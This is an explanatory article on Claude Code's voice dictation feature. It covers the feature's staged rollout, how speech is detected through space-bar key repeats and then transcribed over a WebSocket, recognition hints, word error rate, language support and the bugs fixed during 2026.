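# Voice mode for Claude Code

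## What Anthropic released in March 2026

Voice mode lets developers speak requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of typing them. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, announced on X on 3 March 2026 that about 5% of Claude Code's users had voice mode that day and more would get it over the following weeks. Users with access saw a note on the welcome screen and turned the feature on with the command `/voice`, according to SummarizeMeeting's *Claude Code Gets Voice Mode*. Hall reported in *Anthropic adding voice mode to Claude Code in gradual rollout* that Anthropic would not charge extra for it.

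Voice mode in Claude Code turns the developer's speech into text and puts it where the developer would otherwise have typed. Despite the name, Claude Code still answers in writing.

### Claude Code and the requests it takes

Claude Code started out in the terminal, a text window where many programmers spend a good part of the day typing commands to start programs, run tests and save versions of their code. Anthropic opened it to the general public in May 2025. It is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps, using tools such as file editing and commands, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. It changes the files itself, whereas a plain chatbot prints code for the developer to paste in.

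Anthropic's *Voice dictation*, the documentation page for the new feature, has a typical request as its example: "refactor the auth middleware to use the new token validation helper". "Auth" is short for authentication, which means checking that users are who they claim to be. Middleware is code that sits between an incoming request and the part of the program that answers it, so a website's authentication middleware inspects each request first and rejects those from visitors who have not signed in. A signed-in visitor's browser sends a token, a string of characters that shows the visitor has signed in, and validating the token means checking that it is genuine and has not expired. Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing its outward behaviour. The developer wants the existing middleware to check tokens using a new shared piece of code, the "helper".

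The sentence contains no file names or code. Claude Code has to search the project for the middleware and the helper, read both, rewrite the lines that do the checking, and perhaps run the project's tests to see whether people can still sign in. Before any action that the developer has not already allowed, it shows a permission prompt and waits for an answer. Speech is a plausible way to use such a tool largely because the developer describes the change and Claude Code writes it. Dictating the resulting code, with its brackets, indentation and run-together names, would be much harder than saying those eleven words.

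Claude Code was also a large business by the time voice mode arrived. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic put the product's run-rate revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) at over $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of January, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Run-rate revenue for the whole company was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

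### Dictation under the name of voice mode

Anthropic offers both dictation and spoken conversation. *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*, its guide for users of the Claude apps, explains the difference. Dictation turns speech into text in the message box, which the user can read and edit before sending. The reply is written, and everything else works as it does with a keyboard. In a spoken conversation, Claude replies aloud in a synthetic voice, and the user can interrupt it mid-sentence.

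The guide recommends dictation for people who already know what they want to ask, want to check the wording before sending it, or need an answer they can copy and edit, such as a plan or a table. It recommends spoken conversation for weighing a decision or rehearsing a negotiation. By these criteria, most requests to a coding agent suit dictation, because the developer usually has a specific change in mind and the result is text. Anthropic offers dictation in its chat product, Cowork (a version of the agent for office work) and Claude Code, but offers spoken conversation only in chat.

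The feature released in March 2026 is therefore dictation by Anthropic's own definition, not spoken conversation. In the documentation page's example, the developer types the first part of the middleware request and speaks the rest, and the two parts form a single line of text.

Anthropic calls the Claude Code feature both "voice dictation" and "voice mode". The documentation page is titled "Voice dictation", but typing `/voice` displays "Voice mode enabled", and several error messages also begin with "Voice mode". Anthropic's release notes for March 2026 switch between "voice mode", "voice input" and "Voice STT" (speech-to-text). In the Claude app, however, "voice mode" means spoken conversation, which Anthropic moved to more capable models in July 2026, according to its announcement *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026).

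Voice mode still requires a keyboard and screen, though its name can suggest otherwise. The developer has to press a key to begin each recording (by default, holding down the space bar) and read the reply on the screen. In early coverage, however, SummarizeMeeting promised coding without touching the keyboard in its headline and wrote of hands-free work in its article. Hall described the key correctly but reported that releasing it also sends the request. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the text waits in the prompt until the user presses Enter, unless the user has changed a setting. This wait gives the user a chance to catch a misheard word before Claude Code acts on it.

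### Why 5% of users came first

Software companies rarely release a new feature to everyone on the same day. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) explains the usual reasons and describes a method for automating gradual releases, based on work at the ride-hailing company Uber. The process relies on feature flags, which are switches in the code that turn a feature on or off for a particular user. The company can put the same program on every machine and open the feature to a few people at a time. In the paper's example, the share of users with the feature rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%, with a day at each stage. If something goes wrong, the company turns the flag off and everyone returns to the old version.

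A partial release limits how many people a bad feature hurts. If voice mode had crashed Claude Code for everyone who had it, 95% of users would have been unaffected. A partial release also lets the company compare users who have the feature with users who don't. At the 5% stage of the Uber example, 5% of users have the feature, another 5% without it serve as a control group, and the analysis excludes the remaining 90%. Both groups experience the same outages and holidays, so if crashes increase only among users with the feature, the feature is probably the cause. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which automatic health checks on a test group and a control group determine whether each phase of a release goes ahead.

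A company that wants to stop a bad release quickly has to check its data repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Hourly checks for a week add up to 168. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks. They tried it on Uber's data by randomly splitting users into two groups that had received the same product, so any alarm had to be false. The basic version of the test still raised too many alarms because it treated each observation as independent when many came from the same person. After the engineers corrected for that, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over the whole week.

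Zhao and colleagues distinguish a staged rollout, which checks whether a feature breaks anything, from an A/B test, the standard online experiment for finding out whether a feature succeeds. They also warn that a feature can pass its trial in a few cities and then cause trouble elsewhere, since the people in the trial may not resemble the rest. This warning applies to voice mode because users with access still had to type `/voice` before they could record. The people who spoke to Claude Code in the first week were therefore some fraction of the 5%, and presumably the ones who liked the idea.

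Hall did not report how Anthropic picked the first users or what it measured, so it is unclear how closely the company followed a procedure like Uber's. According to the release notes, on 5 March Anthropic fixed a bug that left the space bar stuck after a failed attempt to start voice input. The notes list a "cold GrowthBook" among the causes; GrowthBook is a service for managing feature flags. A day later Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code keep using old feature-flag values from one session to the next. A user with that bug could presumably have missed a feature Anthropic had switched on, or kept one it had switched off.

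What the notes show best is how much there was to find. Of the fifteen releases that they list from 5 to 26 March, fourteen fixed at least one fault in voice input. Many of the faults depended on the user's machine or connection:

- On Windows, one version of the program could not load the component that records sound.
- On Macs, voice mode failed silently for people whose terminal had never had permission to use the microphone. Other users with the feature turned on sat through a freeze of five to eight seconds at start-up, after the computer had been asleep.
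- On slow connections, a new recording could overlap with the previous one and corrupt the session.
- Some connections failed because a security service took Claude Code for a malicious bot.

A company's own staff, with similar laptops and a good office network, can easily miss faults like these. The notes don't list who found each one, so people outside Anthropic can't tell how many were found by the first 5% of users and how many by internal testing. Anthropic also added ten languages on 5 March, for a total of twenty, and improved the recognition of programming terms on 10 March. Anyone who gave up on voice mode after the first day had therefore used a noticeably cruder version than the one available a week later.

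A different part of Claude Code provides better evidence that internal testing misses problems. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had made the tool worse over the preceding weeks. One of them, from 26 March, was meant to save money by clearing the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared it again at every later turn and became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and a period of use by Anthropic employees, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic promised several remedies, including gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent.

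The same episode counts a little against partial releases, or at least against running many of them carelessly. Anthropic explained that the three changes had reached different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and that two unrelated experiments had made the bug harder to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues deal with this problem by giving each feature its own experiment, which lets engineers trace a drop in quality to one change even when several are under way. Individual users can't do this. The first of Anthropic's three changes, a lower default for how long the model reasons before it answers, went out on 4 March, the day after Shihipar's announcement. A developer who started dictating that week and got worse code than in February could reasonably have blamed dictation.

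## How Claude Code detects and records speech

In voice mode, the user holds down the space bar to talk, as they would the button on a walkie-talkie. But a terminal doesn't usually send a program any signal when a key is pressed or released. It only sends a stream of characters, one for each letter or space the user types.

When a user holds down the space bar, Claude Code receives one space, then a short pause, then many spaces per second. The operating system generates these repeats and the terminal passes them along. Claude Code has to infer from them that the user is holding the key, without interfering with ordinary typing, which uses the space bar after almost every word.

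### Hold mode

Hold mode is the default. As Anthropic describes it, a recording goes through four steps:

1. The user presses the space bar and keeps it down. The first spaces land in the prompt as ordinary text, because a single press still has to type a space.
2. More spaces arrive in quick succession. During this warm-up, the line below the prompt reads "keep holding…".
3. Claude Code deletes the stray spaces and starts recording. The line changes to "listening…", and the cursor becomes a bar that rises and falls with the microphone level.
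4. The user lets go, and the recording ends.

Anthropic calls the warm-up brief but doesn't say how long it lasts. It probably varies between computers, since most operating systems let people choose how long a key must be held before it repeats. Recording starts only after the warm-up, so someone who begins talking while pressing the key may lose the first word. If the moving bar stays flat while the user is talking, no sound is getting through from the microphone. The bar doesn't appear when the reduced motion setting is on.

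Ending a recording is as awkward as starting one because an ordinary terminal sends nothing when a key is released. Claude Code can detect the release only by noticing that the spaces have stopped, so it presumably waits for a gap longer than the normal interval between repeats.

Hold mode can't work for people who have turned off key repeat in the operating system, for instance because a tremor makes them type unwanted letters. One or two spaces appear in the prompt and then nothing happens. Anthropic recommends switching to tap mode in this case. If spaces keep appearing instead, voice mode is probably off, and `/voice hold` turns it on.

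Some newer terminals, including Kitty, Ghostty and WezTerm, support the Kitty keyboard protocol, which can report key releases as well as presses. Claude Code makes some use of the protocol, but a voice mode that depended on it wouldn't work in terminals that lack it. Watching for repeats is cruder, but it works in any terminal that passes them on. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) also lists bugs related to the protocol. Until a fix on 26 March, Claude Code could leave the terminal in an enhanced keyboard mode after quitting, which interfered with Ctrl+C and Ctrl+D. In two other terminals, capital letters came out as lowercase until 9 April.

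### Choosing another key

The warm-up is necessary only because the space bar is also used for typing. A user can avoid it by assigning voice mode a key combination that nobody types by accident, such as meta+k. (Meta is the Alt key on most keyboards and usually the Option key on a Mac.) Many terminals send such a combination as an escape character followed by the letter, a pair that doesn't occur in normal typing. Claude Code can therefore start recording the first time it receives the pair, without waiting for repeats or deleting stray characters.

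On 7 March, four days after the launch, Anthropic (2026) began letting users choose which key starts a recording. The user opens the settings file `keybindings.json` and assigns a new key to the action `voice:pushToTalk`. Only one key can start a recording at a time, so the new key replaces the space bar in both modes.

A plain letter such as "v" is a poor choice for hold mode because Claude Code would still need the warm-up, and pressing it would type the letter into the prompt each time. Caps Lock doesn't work because terminals don't pass it on to the programs running inside them. Since 28 April, Claude Code has displayed an error when someone tries to assign it.

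### Tap mode

The command `/voice tap` turns on tap mode, in which the user taps the space bar once to start recording and again to stop. Claude Code doesn't need to detect a held key, so there is no warm-up. The second tap also sends the request if the transcript has at least three words.

In tap mode, a tap starts a recording only if the prompt is empty. If the prompt contains any text, the tap types a space. The second tap ends the recording whatever the prompt contains. This rule rarely inconveniences people, since they seldom begin a request with a space, but it prevents them from typing the first half of a request and speaking the rest, as Anthropic's middleware example does in hold mode.

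In hold mode, letting go ends the recording, so a user can't easily leave the microphone on by mistake. A distracted user in tap mode could easily forget the second tap, so Claude Code stops by itself after 15 seconds of silence or two minutes in total. Two minutes is enough for around 300 words at an ordinary speaking pace, which is long for a request to a coding agent. The 15-second limit is easier to hit, for example by stopping mid-request to read a file. In the VS Code extension, which runs Claude Code inside Microsoft's code editor, a recording could end this way without explanation until 21 October, when Anthropic added a notice on the microphone button with the reason and an assurance that the text so far is safe.

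Anthropic's release notes up to 10 November 2026 don't list tap mode as an addition, so it is unclear when it arrived. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.195*, the notes for a release of 26 June, lists a fix for automatic sending, which had never worked for Japanese, Chinese or Thai. Automatic sending happens only in tap mode, or in hold mode for users who have turned on automatic sending in the settings, so at least one of those options existed by then.

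Claude Code shows the hint "hold space to speak" under the empty prompt for the first three sessions with voice mode on. The wording doesn't change in tap mode, so people who have just switched to it get the wrong instruction. Users with a custom status line, the strip of information below the prompt, don't see the hint.

### How far the hands are free

In hold mode, the user has to hold down the space bar while talking, which can take a minute or more for a long request. SummarizeMeeting's description of voice mode as hands-free therefore doesn't fit hold mode.

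Tap mode comes closer to hands-free use. Between the two taps, the user can scroll through code with the mouse or hold a page of notes. Someone with sore hands may well find two light taps easier than one long press. But the user still has to press a key to start recording, and again to stop before the silence limit. Neither mode lets the user start a recording with a spoken phrase, as smart speakers do. A developer who can't press keys would need something else to produce the keypress, such as a foot pedal or a separate voice-control program.

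### From the microphone to the program

Claude Code needs the operating system's permission to record from the microphone. The first time someone runs `/voice`, Claude Code checks the microphone, which on a Mac brings up the system's usual permission request. The request is for the terminal application, because Claude Code runs inside it. A developer who has allowed Apple's Terminal and later switches to another terminal, such as iTerm2, therefore has to give permission again. Other programs started from the same terminal can presumably use the microphone too. On Windows, the relevant setting covers desktop applications as a group.

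A Mac user who has refused microphone access can normally turn it on for the terminal in the system settings. If the terminal isn't listed there, Anthropic recommends clearing the stored decision with the command `tccutil reset Microphone`, followed by the terminal's identifier. The user then quits the terminal completely, since macOS doesn't repeat the request for a program that is already running, and reopens it to run `/voice` again. Without the identifier, the command removes microphone access from every application on the computer, so Anthropic warns against running it that way during a call.

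Once it has permission, Claude Code records through a built-in native module on macOS, Windows and Linux. Anthropic compiles the module separately for each kind of system, and a version that doesn't match the machine won't load. Because Linux systems vary the most, Claude Code can fall back there on `arecord`, a command-line recorder that belongs to ALSA, the basic Linux sound system, or on `rec`, part of the audio program SoX. If the module won't load and the machine has neither recorder, `/voice` prints the command for installing one.

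Linux programs make requests of the operating system through shared code called the C library, and Alpine Linux uses a different version of it from most other distributions. Claude Code's recording module was built for the common version and would not load on Alpine. Anthropic supplied a matching module on 21 August.

The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows, doesn't have the kind of sound device ALSA expects. It gets sound through an add-on called WSLg and a program called PulseAudio, which passes audio between applications. SoX can record from PulseAudio, but only with an extra package that the normal installation leaves out. The first version of WSL doesn't have WSLg, so Anthropic tells people using it to run the Windows version of Claude Code instead.

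When recording fails, the error message usually gives some idea of where:

| Message (shortened) | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone access is denied | The terminal has no permission to record | Grant it in the system settings and run `/voice` again |
| Voice mode requires SoX | On Linux, the built-in module would not load and there is no fallback | Install SoX |
| SoX could not open an audio capture device | SoX is present but the machine has no microphone | Use a machine that has one |
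| Could not find a working audio recorder in WSL | SoX cannot reach PulseAudio | Install `sox` and `libsox-fmt-pulse` |
| No audio detected from microphone | The recording ran but contained only silence | Check the default input device and its level |
| No speech detected | Sound arrived but the recogniser found no words in it | Move closer, cut background noise, check the language setting |

After three failed recordings within ten seconds, Claude Code pauses voice mode until ten seconds have passed since the first failure. Before version 2.1.202, only failures to start the microphone counted, so a recorder that started and then stopped without producing any audio could fail repeatedly without triggering the pause.

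### Why remote sessions have no microphone

Voice mode works only if the microphone and Claude Code are on the same computer. Many programmers work on remote computers, usually by connecting from a terminal over SSH, which sends their keystrokes to the remote machine and brings text back but doesn't normally carry sound. If Claude Code is running on a remote server, it can't use the microphone on the programmer's laptop. It can record only from a microphone attached to the server, and there almost never is one.

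The same goes for Claude Code on the web, where the session runs on a remote machine and the developer follows it in a browser. It can also apply to containers, which are sealed-off environments where a program has its own files and settings, even when they run on the developer's own laptop. Programs inside a container can use only the devices someone has deliberately connected, and few people think to connect a microphone.

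Voice mode is unavailable in VS Code's remote sessions, including SSH connections, development containers and Codespaces, GitHub's rented development machines. Anthropic explains that the microphone is on the user's laptop while the Claude Code extension runs on another machine with the project. This can be easy to miss because the editor's window is on the laptop, so everything looks local.

Anthropic says voice mode needs a local microphone and does not work in SSH sessions, and it makes no exception for set-ups that forward sound from the laptop to the server. However, it lists a remote shell "with no audio passthrough" among the likely causes of repeated recording failures, which might suggest that a shell with passthrough would work. Dictation software on the laptop should avoid the problem, because it converts speech to text before anything is sent to the server.

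Background sessions on the developer's own computer don't have this difficulty. In Claude Code's agent view, a screen that lists all of a user's sessions, developers can dictate new tasks and replies to tasks already under way, as long as the machine they are using has a microphone.

### Keyboard faults

Many of the early bugs came from using the space bar both to type and to record speech. Claude Code has to discard the spaces produced by holding the key and keep the ones the user types. In March and April, it sometimes left in spaces from holding the key and sometimes removed spaces the user had typed.

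On 25 March, Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code kept discarding spaces for up to three seconds after the user released the space bar. People who mix speech and typing often start typing as soon as they stop talking, so their first few words would have run together. Claude Code probably received no signal that the key had been released and kept discarding spaces in case more repeats were coming.

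The next day's release fixed the opposite problem, where holding the key could leak characters into the prompt. The same fix stopped some transcripts from being inserted in the wrong part of the text.

Another leak lasted until 9 April. If the user finished one recording and held the key again while Claude Code was still processing the first transcript, dozens of spaces could enter the prompt within a second or two, because a held key repeats quickly. This could easily happen when someone finished a request, remembered a detail and pressed the key again at once. Claude Code would probably have understood the request anyway, but the user had to delete the spaces or send the prompt with them.

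Chinese, Japanese and Korean input also needed a correction. The software for typing these languages can produce a full-width space, which is as wide as a Chinese character. Computers treat it as a different character from the ordinary space, so checking only for ordinary spaces won't detect that a user is holding down the space bar.

Changing the key avoided most of these problems, but until 1 April some combinations with a modifier key failed to start a recording. Terminals differ in how they encode such combinations, which may be why only some failed.

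### Audio faults

The most disruptive audio bugs froze the whole program. According to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.71*, the notes for the 7 March release, the start-up freeze on Macs that had been asleep happened because CoreAudio, the part of macOS that handles sound, was slow to get ready. Claude Code waited for it on its main thread, the sequence of instructions that also handles the keyboard and screen, so the program couldn't respond until CoreAudio was ready.

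On 25 March Anthropic fixed another freeze, which lasted one to eight seconds and happened because Claude Code loaded the recording module at startup. Voice mode stays on between sessions once a user enables it, so someone who had tried it once and gone back to typing could have faced this delay at the start of every session.

Anthropic also needed more than one attempt to fix microphone permission on the Mac. A Mac program needs an entitlement, a declaration in its signed code, before it can request access to certain protected resources, and Claude Code lacked the one for the microphone until 12 March. Without it, macOS didn't show a permission request, which caused the silent failures on Macs. A similar fault kept voice mode from requesting permission on Macs with Apple's own processors until Anthropic fixed it on 1 April.

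On Linux machines without sound hardware, error messages from the ALSA library garbled Claude Code's display. Anthropic fixed this on 25 March for containers, servers without a screen and the first version of WSL. The same release fixed the search for SoX in Termux, a Linux terminal app for Android phones. Claude Code had been looking for the program with a command that Android restricts.

*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.195* fixes a bug that made long-running sessions on the Mac record silence after the default input device changed, which can happen when the user plugs in a headset. Claude Code presumably kept recording from the old device. A user who didn't notice that the bar in the prompt wasn't moving could lose the whole recording.

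On 6 March, Anthropic improved the error message for silent recordings to distinguish them from recordings in which the recogniser found no speech. But before version 2.1.200, which came out after the headset fix, a silent microphone could still produce a message about a failed connection. A user with the wrong microphone selected might have restarted the router instead of checking the sound settings.

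Until 26 June, Claude Code could tell Linux users whose machines had no microphone to install SoX, even if it was already installed. Users who followed the advice got the same message again. Claude Code now distinguishes a missing microphone from a missing copy of SoX. Anthropic had made a smaller fix on 13 May, when it updated the error for WSL users in VS Code to include a suggestion to install the extra package that SoX needs to record through PulseAudio.

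## How the recording becomes text

While the developer talks, Claude Code sends the audio to Anthropic's servers, where a speech recogniser turns it into text. The text appears in the prompt before the recording ends.

Dictation needs sound to travel one way and text the other at the same time, so Claude Code uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets either end send data at any time. An ordinary web request is less suitable because the exchange ends once the server responds. A WebSocket begins as a normal web request to switch to the WebSocket protocol, which the server accepts by replying with status code 101 ("switching protocols").

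Voice mode sends little data. Speech recognisers commonly work from sound measured 16,000 times a second, which at two bytes per measurement is 32 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a two-minute recording, the longest that tap mode allows, would be less than 4 megabytes. Delay matters more than the amount of data, because the sound has to reach the server and the text has to return before the user sees a word.

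### Why the words are dimmed at first

The words appear dimmed in the prompt while the user speaks and turn to normal type when the transcript is final. Until then, the recogniser can revise them based on later sounds.

A typical streaming recogniser cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. A neural network turns those measurements into probabilities for words or parts of words. Many transcripts can fit the same sound, so the recogniser keeps a handful of the most probable ones, extends each as more sound arrives, and drops those that become much less probable than the best. The user sees the transcript that is currently most probable.

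Suppose a developer says "parse the JSON response". Many people pronounce JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, just like the name Jason, so after three words "parse the Jason" may well be the leading candidate. Once the developer says "response", the candidate with "JSON" takes the lead, because "JSON response" is a far more common phrase than "Jason response", and the third word changes on the screen.

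A recogniser could avoid such changes by holding back each word until it was almost certainly correct, but the user would then see an empty prompt while speaking and might think the microphone wasn't working. Showing the guesses early in dimmed text is a reasonable compromise.

When the user releases the key, the recording ends and the recogniser can produce a final transcript. Claude Code inserts it at the cursor and leaves the cursor at the end of the new text. The user can then hold the key again to add more, or first move the cursor to insert a phrase into the middle of the existing text. The final transcript can still be wrong, and tap mode gives the user little chance to check the last few words.

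Holding the key also means the recogniser doesn't have to detect when the speaker has finished, which is difficult. Voice programs without a button usually listen for a pause. CompositeVoice's *deepgram stt*, the documentation for a software library that connects to the speech recognition company Deepgram, lists a setting for how much silence counts as the end of speech, with a default of 10 milliseconds, and another for sending partial transcripts while the user is still speaking. In hold mode, a developer can pause to remember a function's name without ending the recording, as long as they keep the key down.

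### Choosing between words that sound alike

"Cache" and "cash" sound the same, so recognisers tell them apart using what they have learned about which words tend to occur together. A general-purpose recogniser has learned this largely from everyday language. AssemblyAI, a company that sells speech recognition, gives the example of axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests, being transcribed as "axe eos". Another identifier, `bolt.module.paportal`, becomes "bolt module pa portal". AssemblyAI says this happens because a general model writes the most probable sequence of English words, and package names and version strings are statistically unlike English. The company benefits from making general models look bad at this, but its explanation fits how they work.

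One remedy is to tell the recogniser in advance which unusual words to expect. In the standard form of this technique, known as biasing, each candidate transcript gets a bonus for containing expected phrases:

score(W) = log P(W | X) + λ · B(W)

- X is the recorded sound.
- W is one candidate transcript.
- P(W | X) is the probability, according to the recogniser, that the user said W, given the sound X.
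- log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean more likely.
- B(W) is the bonus. In the simplest version it is the number of expected phrases that W contains.
- λ (lambda) is the weight, which sets how much each match is worth. At zero, the hints have no effect.

The recogniser outputs the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a developer says "check the OAuth callback", and the recogniser gives "check the oh auth callback" a probability of 6% and the correct version 2%. (OAuth is a standard that lets people sign in to one service with an account from another.) The logarithms of these probabilities are −2.81 and −3.91, so without hints the recogniser picks the wrong version. If "OAuth" is on the list and λ is 1.5, the correct version's score rises to −2.41 and the recogniser picks it. If λ is only 1, the score rises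 to −2.91, which is still too low.

Adding λ to the logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability by e^λ, where e is about 2.718. The correct version was a third as likely as its rival, so its probability had to be multiplied by more than three for it to win. A λ of 1.5 is enough because it gives a factor of about 4.5, but a λ of 1 gives only 2.7.

A large weight can also cause errors. A team writing accounting software might have "cache" on its list of hints. A developer asks about the "cash balance", and the recogniser scores that phrase as twenty times as likely as "cache balance". With λ at 1.5, "cash" stays well ahead. With λ at 4, the bonus multiplies the odds of "cache" by about 55, and the transcript says "cache balance". Long lists make such errors more likely because more of the hints will sound like ordinary words. For this reason, engineers testing a biasing method often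 measure its errors on the hinted words and on all other words separately.

During streaming, the recogniser keeps only a few candidates, and it may drop the correct one before the user finishes the phrase that triggers the bonus. For example, if the bonus for a project called "payment gateway service" came only with the third word, the recogniser might drop a candidate beginning "payment gateway" before then. Some systems therefore add part of the bonus after each matching word and remove it if the speaker goes on to say something else. A candidate would gain a little for "payment" and lose it if the next word were "failed".

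Programmers can sometimes set the weight. The keyword option that CompositeVoice documents for Deepgram accepts a list of terms, each with an optional weight, as in `Deepgram:2`. Other recognisers pass the hints as an extra input to a neural network trained to use them. The result is similar, but there is no single λ to adjust.

### The hints in Claude Code

According to Anthropic, voice mode's transcription is tuned for coding vocabulary and correctly recognises common terms such as "regex" (a pattern for searching text), "OAuth", "JSON" and "localhost" (the name a computer uses for itself on a network). Claude Code also automatically adds the names of the current project and git branch as recognition hints. Git is the program most developers use to track versions of their code, and a branch is a separate line of work within a project.

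It makes sense to give the recogniser the project and branch names. A project's name may be a word used only inside one company, which a general recogniser could not have learned. Developers often name a branch after the task, and someone on a branch called `oauth-callback-fix` is quite likely to say "OAuth" and "callback" in the next few minutes.

The two hints cover few of the names a developer might mention. A large project has thousands of files, functions and outside packages, and Anthropic doesn't list their names among the hints. Its voice mode instructions also don't describe a way for users to add words. A developer can still describe a file instead of saying its exact name.

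Anthropic does not explain how the hints work or give an error rate for them. They may add a weighted bonus like the one above, or they may be an extra input to the network. The 10 March improvement covered programming terms and repository names (a repository is a project's folder together with its version history), but Anthropic gave no figure for it in the release notes. The claim that voice mode recognises common terms "correctly" is therefore supported only by Anthropic's own statement, and it is unlikely to hold for every accent and microphone.

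In *Claude Code's /voice heard 'clot coat' when I said 'Claude Code'*, Abyzov described trying the feature as soon as it came out. This is limited evidence, since it is one phrase from one speaker, probably recorded before the improvements of 10 March, and the post recommends a competing dictation program, Wispr Flow. It does show that a product's own name can be hard to transcribe. Abyzov's more general complaint was that voice mode doesn't learn from corrections and repeats its mistakes, whereas Wispr Flow remembers a word once the user has corrected it.

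### Measuring the mistakes

Engineers usually measure a recogniser's accuracy by its word error rate. They line up the transcript with what the speaker actually said and count three kinds of error: a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution, S), a missing word (a deletion, D) and an extra word (an insertion, I). They divide the total by N, the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

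Suppose a developer says "Check the OAuth callback on localhost" and the recogniser produces "check the oh auth callback on local host". The two line up like this:

| Spoken | Transcript | Error |
|---|---|---|
| check | check | |
| the | the | |
| OAuth | oh | Substitution |
| | auth | Insertion |
| callback | callback | |
| on | on | |
| localhost | local | Substitution |
| | host | Insertion |

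That makes four errors in six spoken words, an error rate of 67%. This is a very poor score, but any programmer would understand the transcript immediately, and Claude very probably would too.

If the developer says "Do not drop the users table" and the recogniser misses the second word, the transcript reads "Do drop the users table". Dropping a table deletes it and everything in it from the database. The transcript is missing one of the six words, so its word error rate is 17%, a quarter of the first transcript's, but it means the opposite of what the developer wanted.

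The measure gives every word the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless split from a lost "not". It can also exceed 100%. If someone says only "regex" and the transcript reads "reg ex", there are two errors, a substitution and an insertion, for one spoken word, so the error rate is 200%.

The error rate also depends on the scoring rules. Engineers normally ignore capital letters and punctuation, and some also treat variants such as "localhost" and "local host" as the same. Under that rule, the first example would have two errors instead of four, and its rate would fall from 67% to 33% for the same transcript. Error rates from two companies are hard to compare unless both used the same recordings and rules.

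Even a low word error rate leaves a fair number of requests with mistakes. Anthropic's documentation gives an eleven-word example request about authentication middleware. If a recogniser got 5% of words wrong and the errors fell at random, about 43% of requests that long would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^11). Real errors tend to cluster on difficult words and noisy recordings, so the true share is probably lower, but a developer who speaks dozens of requests a day should still expect to correct some of them.

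### Languages

The ten languages that Anthropic added on 5 March were Russian, Polish, Turkish, Dutch, Ukrainian, Greek, Czech, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian. Judging by the current list, the original ten were English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. In September 2026 the total was still twenty.

Chinese and Arabic are the most notable languages missing from the list. Automatic sending, which Anthropic repaired in June, is meant to work for Chinese and Thai, even though neither is on the list. Anthropic may have been preparing to add them, or the list may be out of date.

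Automatic sending requires at least three words, which were hard to count in Japanese, Chinese and Thai because these languages don't put spaces between words. A program that looked for spaces would count a whole sentence as one word, so it would fall short of the minimum. Claude Code now identifies the individual words. Word error rate is hard to measure for the same reason, so engineers often count wrong characters instead for Chinese and Japanese.

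Claude Code takes the language of the recording from the `language` setting and doesn't detect it from the speech. The setting accepts a code such as `ja` or a name such as "japanese", and Claude Code assumes English if it is empty. The same setting determines the language of Claude's written replies, which is inconvenient for a developer who wants to speak Polish and read the answers in English. The VS Code extension offers a partial workaround, because dictation there follows the editor's own speech setting if `language` is empty.

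If the language setting contains a language that voice mode doesn't support, dictation falls back to English, but written replies stay in the chosen language. A Finnish developer can get good answers in Finnish but garbled transcripts, because the English recogniser matches their speech to English words. Since 14 March, `/voice` has shown the dictation language when it starts and warned if the chosen language is unsupported. Before that, users had to work out the cause from the transcripts.

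Developers in many countries also mix languages, for instance by using "callback" and "branch" in a German sentence. Anthropic doesn't report how well voice mode handles this.

### When the connection fails

In March, Anthropic fixed several faults between the user's computer and the recogniser. The earliest occurred when the user released the key. Until 10 March, Claude Code sometimes displayed "No speech detected" after a recording that did contain speech. Anthropic doesn't give the cause, but Claude Code may have stopped waiting too soon. People tend to release the key as they finish the last word, which still has to reach the server and come back as text.

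The same release fixed the reverse problem. An old transcript could fill the prompt again after the user had sent the request, so a user in a hurry could have sent it twice.

On 11 March, Claude Code began to retry automatically when a connection failed because the user had quickly pressed the key again. Each recording needs a working connection, and people who speak in short bursts can request a new connection before the program has finished with the previous one.

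The bot problem, which Anthropic fixed on 19 March, came from Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for Anthropic and many others and tries to block malicious bots. Cloudflare identifies them partly by how a program opens an encrypted connection, including which encryption methods it offers and in what order. This pattern is called a TLS fingerprint, after the standard for encrypting web traffic, and each browser has a characteristic one. Claude Code's fingerprint didn't look like a browser's, so Cloudflare could refuse the connection before any sound reached the recogniser.

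A day later, on 20 March, Anthropic fixed a bug that kept voice mode from recovering when a connection dropped without warning. A server normally sends a closing message when it ends a WebSocket connection. Without that message, the program at the other end may keep sending audio that nobody receives. After a failed retry, Claude Code had also been showing a message to check the network instead of the real error, which could lead people to look for a network fault that didn't exist.

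On Windows, voice mode could fail with the error "WebSocket upgrade rejected with HTTP 101", although 101 is the code a server sends to accept a WebSocket. The server had apparently accepted the connection, but Claude Code treated the response as a rejection. Anthropic fixed this on 1 April.

The current messages separate these cases more clearly. "Voice connection failed" means that the connection broke down before the recording reached the transcription service, and the user should check the network. A message that a server rejected the connection, followed by a status code, means that the network is working. Codes in the 400 range usually point to an expired sign-in, or to a proxy (a machine that relays a company's web traffic) or bot-protection service that responded in place of the transcription service. Anthropic suggests signing in again with `/login`, then checking for a VPN or proxy.

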